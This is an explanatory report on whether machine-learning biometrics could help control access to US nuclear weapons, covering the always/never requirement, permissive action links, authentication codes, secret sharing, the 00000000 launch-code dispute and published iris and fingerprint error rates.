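# Using AI to control access to nuclear weapons: benefits, failure modes and the case for keeping humans in the loop

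## What controlling access to a nuclear weapon involves

Access control for nuclear weapons consists of the rules and devices that determine who may reach a weapon, who may command its use and who may unlock it. The United States relies on guards, personnel files, secret codes and coded locks. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer derives its rules from data, may come to do some of this work. In June 2025 Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggested using it to flag worrying information about people who already work with nuclear weapons and to recognize those people when they ask for entry. Whether either use is a good idea depends on what the existing arrangements have to achieve, which is harder than keeping strangers out.

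### The always/never requirement

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, sets out the basic requirement that a US weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (August 2026), an order from the department that designs and builds the warheads, defines two ways control can fail. "Deliberate unauthorized use" covers a malicious detonation without national authority and the theft of a nuclear explosive. "Denial of authorized use" covers any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon's proper use or intended functioning. Because the second definition concerns acts, it seems to exclude a lock that jams without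 tampering, even though the jam would also stop the crew from using the weapon.

The two halves conflict because a barrier affects everyone who tries to pass it. A guard with a longer checklist, or a face-recognition camera on a stricter setting, will stop more intruders but also delay more authorized people. Relaxing the check reverses both effects. A check that distinguishes the two groups more reliably can reduce the conflict, but no known check eliminates it. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) calls this problem the "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the United States could employ its weapons quickly, yet the weapons must not be so usable that one person's action or a mechanical error could set one off.

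The Cold War supplied examples at both extremes. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, reproduces a report to President Kennedy about allied airfields where a nuclear-armed aircraft stood ready for take-off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The weapon was ready for use, as "always" requires, but had little visible protection against unauthorised use. By the late 1970s American planners also had the opposite worry, that a Soviet strike on the national leadership might leave nobody to release an intact arsenal. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states which enable lower-level commanders to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation.

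The Pentagon sets numerical limits for "never" in the case of accidents. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per event in a crash, fire or similar accident. Engineers can set such figures because lightning and burning fuel do not adapt to the design. The handbook chapter has no matching figure for a determined person. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that now governs the subject, defines "prevent" only as minimizing the possibility of an event, without any absolute assurance. "Never" is therefore a goal for the people who design access controls, and they have to show that any new device moves the whole system closer to that goal without giving up too much of "always".

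### Four access points

In the US system, a person or an order must pass four separate checks, each decided by a different person or mechanism.

The Pentagon's 2024 instruction defines access to a nuclear weapon as being close enough to tamper with it or damage it. Without proper controls, just being inside the exclusion area, the restricted zone around the weapon, counts as unauthorized access. Security forces guard the area, and only people with a strict need to know may enter certain sectors. Only members of a reliability program may go near a weapon unescorted. Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people who both understand the task must be present whenever anyone has authorized access. Each must be able to notice a wrong or unauthorized action, so colleagues keep checking each other after they enter.

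*Continued certification of staff.* Before anyone can request entry, a certifying official must judge them reliable enough for nuclear duties. That judgment can be revised at any time while the person holds the post. The military does this through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), and people who stop meeting its standards lose their nuclear duties.

*Authentication of a launch order.* Authentication means checking that a person or an order is genuine. Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a policy that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a National Security Council document of 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the President would identify himself to military officials at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, which he carries on a card known as the "biscuit". He would then send the order to the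 Pentagon and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for carrying it out. The Secretary of Defense or another official would generally verify that the order came from the President, according to Brookings' *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020).

Air Force crews further down the chain of command also check the order itself. They train continuously in procedures for establishing that an execution order is valid and authentic, according to *USAF, Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, a summary of the service's 2015 doctrine from The President and the Bomb. Officials therefore use codes to authenticate the person giving the order, and crews use codes to authenticate the message.

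*Unlocking the weapon.* A device makes the final check. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines cannot launch without a code sent from outside, and bomber crews need one to use their bombs or cruise missiles. Some weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Not every weapon has all of these features. These devices all respond only to the code, regardless of who enters it.

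### Authorization, environment, intent

The last two access points follow a rule that Anderson gives as "authorization, environment, intent", three conditions that must hold before a US warhead can detonate. The President or a lawful successor must have authorized the use of that weapon. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of its proper use. For example, a missile warhead has to experience zero gravity, and an artillery shell an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Finally, the officer in command of the aircraft, ship or other unit must unambiguously command the weapon's use. Atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to the target and set off with a timer, had no distinctive flight to sense, so a special container replaced the environmental condition.

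The Pentagon's handbook describes how designers build part of this into hardware. Modern safety requirements call for two independent safety switches in each firing set, the part of a warhead that triggers the explosion. One switch opens only on a signal that represents human intent. Designers may not store that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other switch opens only on a signal, usually from onboard sensors, that represents the correct trajectory. If a flaw defeats one switch, the other still protects the weapon.

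None of these conditions requires the weapon to identify anyone. A code conveys authorization, physical conditions establish the environment, and a deliberate action by whoever is at the controls signals intent. The designers relied on guards, certification and the two-person rule to make sure the right people were at the controls. If machine learning has a place in access control, it fits most naturally among these checks on people, which come before anyone touches a code.

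### Identity, authority and soundness

A check on a person can cover three things that are easy to confuse: identity, authority and soundness. Identity is whether this is the right person. Authority is whether that person may do what they are now trying to do. Soundness is whether the order or action is lawful, sane and sensible in the circumstances.

Recognizing a person does not establish that they are authorized. A camera may correctly identify a technician whom the certifying official removed from nuclear duties that morning, and the gate will open if nobody has updated the access records. A code does not prove identity by itself either, because the codes on the biscuit show only that the sender has the President's card. Officials infer from this, and from whatever else they can hear or see, that they are dealing with the President. A machine that matched his voice or face could at most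 strengthen that inference.

The US procedure includes, by design, few checks on whether the President's order is sound. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. An earlier version of the congressional brief, from the Congressional Research Service (2021), mentions a "decision conference" in which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's primary military adviser, would help to authenticate the order and make sure that the President was fully informed. This gives advisers a chance to speak but no veto. Members of the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority, so legality is the only part of soundness that someone down the chain has formal grounds to question.

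Major Harold Hering of the Air Force raised the remaining difficulty in 1973, when he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Wikipedia's *Nuclear football*, the Air Force discharged him for asking, and the procedure still has no safeguard to ensure this. Current reform proposals address the same gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that reformers now concentrate on preventing an unwise first strike rather than an unauthorized launch. Better recognition technology would not help them prevent an unwise strike ordered by the president.

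The distinction matters for military officers as well as presidents. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Anderson writes that all three senior officers on board had to agree, and that one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. A perfect identity check would have passed all three men. The rule that they all had to agree worked as a safeguard because it required two more people to judge whether firing was right.

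Recognition establishes only a person's identity. This is useful because an impostor at a weapons area is a real danger, but even a system that recognizes people extremely well can leave questions of authority and soundness unresolved.

### What machine learning would add

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A machine-learning system is instead trained on many examples, such as photographs labeled to show which ones depict the same person. During training, the system adjusts internal numbers called parameters until its outputs fit the examples. During inference, it applies those parameters to something new, such as the face in front of a camera, and produces a result. As Lin stresses, the method is fundamentally statistical, and people who inspect the parameters of an advanced system generally cannot translate them into rules they understand.

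Unlike a code lock, which checks for an exact match, a system that decides on entry in this way judges how closely a face or a walk resembles the stored record, because the same person never looks or moves in exactly the same way twice. It can therefore make a *false acceptance*, letting in someone it should refuse, or a *false rejection*, refusing someone it should let in. These errors are small-scale versions of the two failures that the always/never requirement is meant to prevent. An impostor who gets through the gate still faces the two-person rule and the locks on the weapon. A certified technician who cannot get in may lose a few minutes on a quiet day, but the same delay during an alert could have serious consequences.

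Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, makes his proposal under the last of five principles for AI in the nuclear field, that AI could strengthen human control over the weapons in the right context. The first use he proposes is in continued certification. Because the PRP evaluates its members continuously, the authorities must consider a large amount of information as it arrives. Lin suggests that an AI system could go through this information and flag items of concern for further human review, but the certifying official would still make the decision.

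The second use Lin discusses is controlling entry. Someone at the gate presents a pattern, such as a way of walking, and the system compares it with patterns already known to belong to that person. Lin reasons that because machine learning is good at recognizing patterns, it may well suit access control for nuclear weapons. He does not specify whether the machine would open the gate itself or only advise a guard. A false acceptance would let the wrong person in if the machine controlled the gate, but an alert guard might still catch the error if the machine only gave advice.

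Lin's proposal is best read as a reason to investigate both uses. His argument for them is short and cautiously worded, and he offers no error rates or trial results. He warns that machine learning produces bad outputs from bad data and that its inner workings are hard to explain, and both warnings apply to a recognition system at a weapons area. A system that is good at recognizing patterns in general may also not be good at it when a capable adversary is trying to supply a false one. Lin lists conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky, but he does not apply them one by one to his own two suggestions.

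### What is publicly known about deployment

Lin wrote in mid-2025 that nobody outside government knew how any specific nation used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. At a US symposium earlier that year, Air Force and Space Force officers described what they would like AI to do in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that carry warnings, decisions and orders. The uses reported in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) included finding the safest route for a message, analyzing data and predicting maintenance needs, but not recognizing people at a gate.

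Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, judge it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI into US systems has already begun. They infer this from statements by STRATCOM's commander and from work that OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. The inference is reasonable, but research and model testing are some way short of operational use, and they expect AI mainly to help warn of attacks and support decisions. Their conclusion does not directly support the idea that a learned system already controls access to weapons.

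The nearest documented precedent is an older technology, iris recognition, which identifies people by the pattern in the colored part of the eye. According to Anderson, it grew out of work that the US Department of Energy funded to control entry to its plutonium store. Using a bodily trait as a credential at a nuclear site is therefore not new, but a plutonium store is not a weapons area, and the use of biometrics there is not evidence about the newer learned systems that Lin has in mind.

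Any such system at a US weapons area would probably have to satisfy the 2024 instruction, which *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (Department of the Air Force, 2026) still treats as the basis of the Air Force's own program. The instruction requires software, equipment and personnel to be formally certified before nuclear operations and regularly evaluated afterwards. It also widened one of the Pentagon's four standards for nuclear weapons, which had called for adequate security and now covers unauthorized access "by physical or digital means". A camera that uses a trained model would guard against unauthorized physical access, but it would also create a new opening for digital access.

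The record is clearer on the decision to launch. Lin found no serious proposal that any computer, with or without AI, should make it, and he regards talk of handing the launch codes to ChatGPT as a caricature. At the 2025 symposium, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force promised that a human, the President, would always decide. The formal US commitment, dating from 2022, is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Lin notes that it is unclear whether such promises cover even the assessment of warning data. It is less clear still whether they cover a gate at a storage site, where a machine might turn away a technician on an ordinary working day, when the President has no decision to make.

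## Code locks, authentication codes and shared keys

A learned authenticator is a machine-learning system that accepts or rejects people based on measured traits such as face or gait. At a nuclear weapons site, it would be used alongside controls that rely mostly on secret numbers. A surprising amount about these controls is public. For some of them, engineers can state exactly how likely an attacker is to succeed, and a learned authenticator, such as a camera system at the gate, has to meet the same standard.

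### The 1962 order

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons assigned to both American and allied forces. It came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

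Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a technical review eight days earlier. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in combat, or keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing arrangements already achieved the first at least in part, while the last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

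Accounts differ on which aim mattered most. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) names control over allies as the original motive. Anderson believes that the government justified the policy to Congress on those grounds but worried more about a deranged officer. Wiesner's list does not settle the question because he ranked the aims by difficulty, not importance. But Kennedy chose the broadest of five proposed programs, three of which covered only weapons for allied forces, so he evidently wanted locks on American-held weapons too.

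The US military strongly opposed the locks, according to Bellovin. Officers resented the suggestion that anyone needed to guard against them, and they feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner answered that the equipment was too simple to cause many failures of its own. A weapon would stay inoperable if the code never arrived from headquarters, but he regarded this as a problem of communication and management. He added that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, commanders could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore both the readiness and the weaker control that existed before the locks.

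The generals came to support the locks when they saw that locked weapons could go close to the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program that status in March of that year. Wiesner had expected that Kennedy's chosen option would take until August 1964. It took far longer, and Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey were still unprotected in 1974.

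### Permissive action links

This program produced the locks known as PALs. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the early electromechanical models took a four-digit code, later ones took six digits and the most recent type takes twelve. Four digits allow ten thousand codes, six allow a million and twelve allow a trillion. Designers had a practical reason to stop at twelve, as Anderson notes, because the US weapons laboratories found that people could not use longer passwords under battlefield conditions.

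A thief who tried one code per second could try every six-digit code in less than twelve days, so later PALs allow only a limited number of tries. If there are *N* equally likely codes and the lock permits *k* different guesses, the chance of guessing the right one is *k*/*N*. For example, ten guesses at a six-digit code would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

After too many wrong codes, the lock blocks further attempts. Crews could reset one four-digit model, but Bellovin writes that the weapon will permanently disable itself. Either response conflicts with the "always" half of the always/never requirement, that the weapon work whenever its use is authorized, because a saboteur who reached it could enter wrong codes on purpose to put it out of action, at least temporarily.

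An attacker might also try to bypass the lock without the code. Bellovin found that this was difficult but possible with early PALs and does not appear to be possible with the newest. Designers have added mechanisms that ruin a stolen weapon without a nuclear explosion, and destroying the code is always a priority. Anderson quotes the assurance target, which is that someone who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to set it off without the code. Confidence that a weapon meets this target comes from engineering judgment and testing, including hostile attempts by competing agencies to break in, rather than from the number of digits in the code.

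When engineers tested a control device carried on airborne command posts, they found that chip fragments a millimeter across had survived its protective explosion. They rewrote the software to store every key in two parts, more than a millimeter apart on the chip, so that a fragment that size could not contain a whole key. A learned authenticator would need testers equally determined to find its weaknesses.

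If every weapon had the same code, a technician who serviced a single lock might learn how to open them all. Using a different code for each small batch limits the damage and lets the President release, say, all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else. But one order from the President may also have to unlock many batches. To allow this, headquarters can work out each weapon's code from a universal unlock code. The calculation is impractical to reverse, so a technician who knows one weapon's code cannot use it to find the universal one.

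### Authentication codes

A PAL checks a number that someone enters at the weapon. When orders are sent by radio or telephone, an enemy may be able to send messages too. An authentication code lets the receiver test whether an order came from someone who shares a secret key. Because sender and receiver use each key only once, codes can be designed to protect equally well no matter how much computing power an enemy has.

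Anderson explains this with a toy example. A commander will send a subordinate a number from 000 to 999, which means either "Attack Russia" or "Attack China". They have agreed on two secrets in advance. Even numbers mean Russia and odd numbers mean China, and a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Only 012, 349 (337 + 12) and 686 (2 × 337 + 12) pass this test, so the commander can send 012 or 686 for Russia and 349 for China.

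Suppose an enemy takes over the line. He knows how the scheme works, including the divisor 337, but not the two secrets. Division by 337 can leave any remainder from 0 to 336, so any number he sends has a 1 in 337 chance of passing. Even if it passes, he will not know which country he has named.

Now suppose he first intercepts a genuine 012, adds 337 and sends 349 instead. The remainder is still 12, but because 337 is odd, the number has changed from even to odd. The subordinate will always accept this forgery and attack China.

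Cryptographers call a blind attempt to forge a message *impersonation* and the alteration of a genuine message *substitution*. The same code is fairly strong against impersonation and useless against substitution, so we can't judge how secure it is without specifying what the attacker can see and do.

Giving each order its own secret remainder, such as 12 for Russia and 200 for China, instead of relying on odd and even, removes the weakness in the example. An enemy who intercepts 012 learns only that the remainder for China is not 12, so his substitution succeeds 1 time in 336. But two of the 337 remainders are now valid, so a blind forgery succeeds 2 times in 337, twice as often as before. Longer numbers and a larger divisor would reduce both risks, but the designer still has to consider both attacks when choosing the length.

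Error rates for a learned authenticator need the same treatment. The rate at which a gate camera admits random strangers is comparable to the 1 in 337, because both apply to an unprepared impostor. The chance may be very different for someone who has studied one technician's face and set out to imitate it.

### Secret sharing and two-person control

If only one person holds a secret, that person may misuse it or die without passing it on. To guard against the second danger, American planners who feared a Soviet strike on the leadership wanted a backup system in which several officials or commanders could unlock weapons together.

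Cutting a code in half to share it between two people makes it easier to guess. Someone who has six digits of a twelve-digit code only needs to guess the other six, which reduces the possibilities from a trillion to a million. Banks avoid this with cash-machine keys by giving two people numbers that add up to the key, so neither number is useful alone. This method requires both people to be alive, reachable and willing. Anderson points out that nobody can be sure the people at the controls would agree, without discussion, to "unleash Armageddon".

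In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented secret sharing, which lets a group of keyholders recover a code even if some of them are missing. If the code is 7, for example, someone can mark a height of 7 on the vertical axis of a graph, draw a random sloping line through that point, and give each keyholder a different point further along the line. Any two keyholders can then draw a line through their points and read the code where it crosses the axis. One keyholder alone cannot work out the code, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height.

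For example, suppose the code is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. Three holders might receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Together, the first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 10 to get the code. The first holder alone knows only that the code is 10 minus an unknown slope. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share leaves every code equally likely.

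Adding a dimension allows more complicated rules. In Anderson's example, Britain wants two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals to be able to arm a weapon if the Prime Minister is assassinated. The code is a point on an axis. Each minister receives a point on a line through the code, and each general receives a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers can reconstruct the line, while three generals, or two generals and a minister, can reconstruct the plane. They then find the code where the line or plane meets the axis. Britain's missile submarines actually use a simpler arrangement, in which the officers control safes that hold the arming material and a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use the weapons.

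Two-person control applies the same principle to actions, so that no individual can proceed alone. American land-based missiles also require more than one crew to act. The Federation of American Scientists describes squadrons of 50 missiles with five launch crews, each with two officers who must turn their keys simultaneously. The missiles launch if two of the five crews do so. One rogue crew therefore could not launch by itself, and an enemy could knock out three crews without preventing an authorized launch. The launch would also go ahead if all six officers in three of the crews refused the order.

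Secret sharing requires a set number of shares but does not verify who supplies them. Two points on the line produce the code even if one person stole both. Military users therefore need further rules, for example to prevent a deputy from ending up with both shares when the commander dies. Requiring a second person also does not help if the two agree to break the rules. POGO, a US watchdog group, cites press reports from 2008 that two officers at Minot Air Force Base had taken classified launch devices home after signing a document stating that they had destroyed them.

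The Soviet Union put more trust in mutual surveillance. Bellovin recounts that the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

### How the President proves his identity

The "biscuit" that identifies the President is reportedly a piece of plastic the size of an index card. It carries a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this code only identifies the President, so it is a misconception that he holds "the nuclear codes".

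Once the command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, accepts the president's code, its staff turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Launch crews then take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with the authentication codes in the message.

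Presidents have not always kept the card safe. Jimmy Carter is rumored to have sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit jacket. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. That is hard to reconcile with a code that changes daily, since the next replacement should have exposed the loss. Still, any credential that a person has to carry can be lost, and a president without the card may be unable to identify himself.

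Anyone who obtains a code can use it, whereas a face or a walk belongs to one person. This is the main reason to consider adding a machine-learning system that recognizes people. The advantage of a randomly chosen code is that engineers can calculate the odds of guessing it from the number of digits. They can find the error rates of a camera-based system only by testing it on people.

The owners of a code can also change it after a theft, which they can't do with a technician's face. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force replaces the Minuteman launch codes every year. The process is expensive and can take up to 20 hours, and teams have to go to the launch facilities with extra guards.

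### The 00000000 dispute

The odds of guessing a code also depend on whether it is secret. An eight-digit code has a hundred million possible values, but they offer no protection if everyone knows which one is in use. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, claimed that this was the case until 1977.

Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, wrote that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missile force, had quietly set the locks to eight zeros. His crew's launch checklist required them to check that nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digit. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who believed he had personally seen to the locks, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair attributed the zeros to SAC worrying less about an unauthorized launch than about a safeguard that might interfere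 with a wartime order.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused two kinds of device. A PAL is part of the weapon and sits behind its tamper-resistant barrier, while a use control system regulates the missile or other launch vehicle. If a thief detached the warhead from a missile that had only use control, the lock would stay with the missile, and only the warhead's other safety mechanisms would hinder its use.

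The distinction also affects whether anyone disobeyed orders. Kennedy's 1962 order applied to weapons with NATO commands, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) deferred any decision about PALs for Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready. Zeros on a Minuteman launch panel would therefore not have violated the order, although Blair thought they violated its spirit.

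Bellovin did not deny that the code had been eight zeros. He was "not particularly surprised", given how much the Pentagon feared a malfunction that would block the use of nuclear weapons. But the military told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with evidence from Air Force technical manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches on the launch enable panel. Its launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to "enable" but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual added that step. Blair also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which records that SAC needed to remove the enable code from the launch control centers. From then on, the code would arrive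 with the launch order.

This is strong evidence, even though Blair selected it and the passage he quotes from the history does not mention zeros. The denial could still be literally true if the zeros were only a resting position for the switches and the panel stored the real code somewhere else, which the wording of the 1973 manual allows. Either way, the crew already had everything they needed to enable the missiles, so the lock did nothing to stop an unauthorized launch.

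SAC made the change in 1977 largely to save money. It wanted fewer crews to work more shifts, and to make up for this by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty. Blair says that crews had been doing this for years in violation of the two-person rule. SAC made the lock a real obstacle only when it wanted to relax that rule officially, because it then had to ensure that nobody could launch the missiles without an outside code while one officer slept.

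If Blair is right, operators who fear being locked out may disable a safeguard but leave it in place, and their superiors may believe for years that it works. Wiesner's review had already allowed commanders to do something similar openly, by releasing the combination to the custodian in the field. Operators could bypass a learned authenticator even more easily. If it kept refusing certified technicians, they could lower the score a face needed to pass or let people in by another entrance, and an official inspecting the gate would still see the camera in place.

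## How a learned authenticator accepts or rejects a person

A learned authenticator converts each recording of a face, an iris or another trait into a list of numbers and measures how closely that list matches a stored one. The operator sets how close the match must be, and that threshold determines how often the system admits a stranger or refuses a certified technician.

### From enrollment to match score

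The process starts with enrollment, when staff confirm who someone is by other means, such as identity documents, and a sensor records the trait. The system turns the recording into a template, which it stores and compares with later samples. If staff enroll the wrong person, the system will keep recognizing that person reliably. A bad recording can also cause errors long afterwards. In *Iris Recognition Performance in Children* (2021), which followed children over several years, one child's poor enrollment image made the software reject 14 of 16 comparisons at the 18-month visit.

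When an enrolled person comes to the gate, the sensor captures a new sample. *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026) describes the next steps for ArcIris, an iris system whose code the researchers have published. One neural network marks the pixels that belong to the iris, and another estimates the circles at its inner and outer edges. The software then unrolls the ring between the circles into a rectangular strip, which reduces the effect of a wide or narrow pupil. A larger network converts the strip into a list of numbers, called a template, which takes up about 8 kilobytes.

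The same researchers built a related system, TripletIris. During training, the network receives three images at a time, two of the same eye and one of a different eye. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the lists for the matching images move closer together and the list for the third moves away. Khan and colleagues trained both systems on 286,649 images of 2,759 eyes. A network trained this way can usually also distinguish eyes it was not trained on, so a site could enroll a new technician without retraining it.

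John Daugman's original iris method applies mathematical filters that an engineer chose, whereas nobody chooses the features that a learned system measures. The filters turn the strip into a string of ones and zeros, and the method then calculates the proportion of digits that differ between two eyes.

Software then compares the new list with the template and calculates a match score. Suppose each list has only two numbers and a technician's template is (0.6, 0.8). One common score is found by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, so an identical list scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A new list of (0.8, 0.6) from the technician scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a stranger's list of (1, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts the technician and refuses the stranger.

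Scores on real systems can be harder to interpret. VeriEye, a commercial iris matcher, gives 0 for no match and 1,580 for a perfect one, and the score is not the probability that the person is genuine. *Longitudinal Performance of Iris Recognition in Children* (2023) used a threshold of 36 because at that setting the software wrongly matches about one in 1,000 pairs of different eyes. Most comparisons of the same eye scored between 100 and 700, so a score of 200 passed comfortably despite being far from perfect.

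A gate can make this comparison in two ways. In one-to-one matching, the person first claims an identity, for example by presenting a badge, and the system checks only that person's template. In one-to-many matching, the system searches every template for a match, so the person doesn't need a badge, but a stranger is more likely to be accepted by mistake. If a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one template, he has an almost 1% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 templates.

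### Error rates and the threshold

Engineers measure the two kinds of error by running many comparisons for which they already know the right answer. An impostor comparison uses samples from different people, and a genuine comparison uses samples from the same person. For a threshold *t*, the definitions in *Iris recognition in cases of eye pathology* (2018) amount to:

False match rate: FMR(*t*) = impostor comparisons that score *t* or higher ÷ all impostor comparisons

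False non-match rate: FNMR(*t*) = genuine comparisons that score below *t* ÷ all genuine comparisons

Raising *t* can only reduce the first rate or leave it unchanged, and can only increase the second or leave it unchanged. The size of the trade-off depends on the system. Quinn, Grother and Matey (2018), in *IREX IX Part One*, measured it for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests biometric software. They ran 166,000 genuine and a billion impostor comparisons of single eyes, using images collected in the field. Three of the 46 algorithms they tested had these false non-match rates:

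| False match rate allowed | NEC 6 | IrisID 4 | FotoNation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.9% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Cutting false matches by a factor of 10,000 increased wrongful refusals by only about a third for the NEC algorithm, but more than doubled them for the IrisID algorithm. Quinn and colleagues explain that a small fraction of very poor images causes most iris errors. If someone blinks, the score will be too low to pass at any sensible threshold, so relaxing the threshold helps little. A weapons site with an algorithm like NEC's could therefore set a strict threshold with only a modest increase in wrongful refusals, and concentrate on getting better images.

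Research papers often give a single figure, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common. NIST has dropped this figure from its current iris test because operators rarely use a threshold near that point. It would be a particularly poor guide for a weapons area, where admitting an intruder and delaying a technician have very different consequences.

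Both formulas also leave out samples that the software can't process, so a published false non-match rate may not count everyone the gate turns away. If 2% of captures fail and the software wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, the gate will turn away 2.98% of certified people at the first attempt. Khan and colleagues report that on a set of 20,000 images from 1,000 people, many with glasses or reflections, VeriEye had a false non-match rate of 0.00% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, but failed to process 2.35% of the images. On a set that deliberately included closed eyelids and bad exposures, it failed to process 22.81%.

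### Iris, fingerprint, face, voice and gait

Iris recognition is the biometric with the closest connection to nuclear security, because the US Department of Energy funded its development to guard the department's plutonium store. Anderson calls it the most accurate biometric method known, and India later adopted it for Aadhaar, its national identity system. That record offers only limited support for learned systems, because their accuracy depends on how they are trained as well as on the trait they measure.

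Khan and colleagues' two systems, ArcIris and TripletIris, learned from the same images but used different networks and training methods. NIST tested them on a search of a million field-collected images from 500,000 people, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for people not enrolled produced a match. ArcIris missed 4.8% of enrolled people, and TripletIris missed 32.6%. In results NIST last updated in May 2026, another algorithm missed 0.51% under the same conditions. On one set of good laboratory images, the gap between ArcIris and TripletIris was less than one percentage point, so a buyer who saw only that result could seriously underestimate the difference in the field.

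NIST's iris test now covers only one-to-many searches. The one-to-one results of Quinn and colleagues are older but closer to how a gate with badges would work. With both eyes, the best algorithm they tested had a false non-match rate of 0.57% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Using two eyes typically cut false non-matches to about a third of the one-eye rate. The improvement was smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, because a person who blinks usually closes both eyes. NIST reports that discarding the worst 1% of searches by image quality would remove almost 20% of misses. A gate could similarly take another image when the first is poor.

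Fingerprint systems also rarely miss enrolled people in large searches. Neurotechnology, a biometrics company, says that its algorithm missed 0.02% of enrolled people when NIST searched 1.6 million records using both index fingers. In NIST results reported in Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*, the miss rate for another company, Innovatrics, fell from 1.6% with the four fingers of the left hand to 0.22% with the four fingers of each hand.

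| Sample | Strangers wrongly matched | Enrolled people missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both irises | 1% | 0.51% | NIST |
| Both irises | 0.1% | 0.61% | NIST |
| One iris | 1% | 1.2% | NIST |
| One iris | 0.1% | 11.3% | NIST |
| Two index fingers | 0.1% or less | 0.02% | Neurotechnology |
| Four fingers of left hand | 0.1% or less | 1.6% | Biometric Update |
| Four fingers of each hand | 0.1% or less | 0.22% | Biometric Update |

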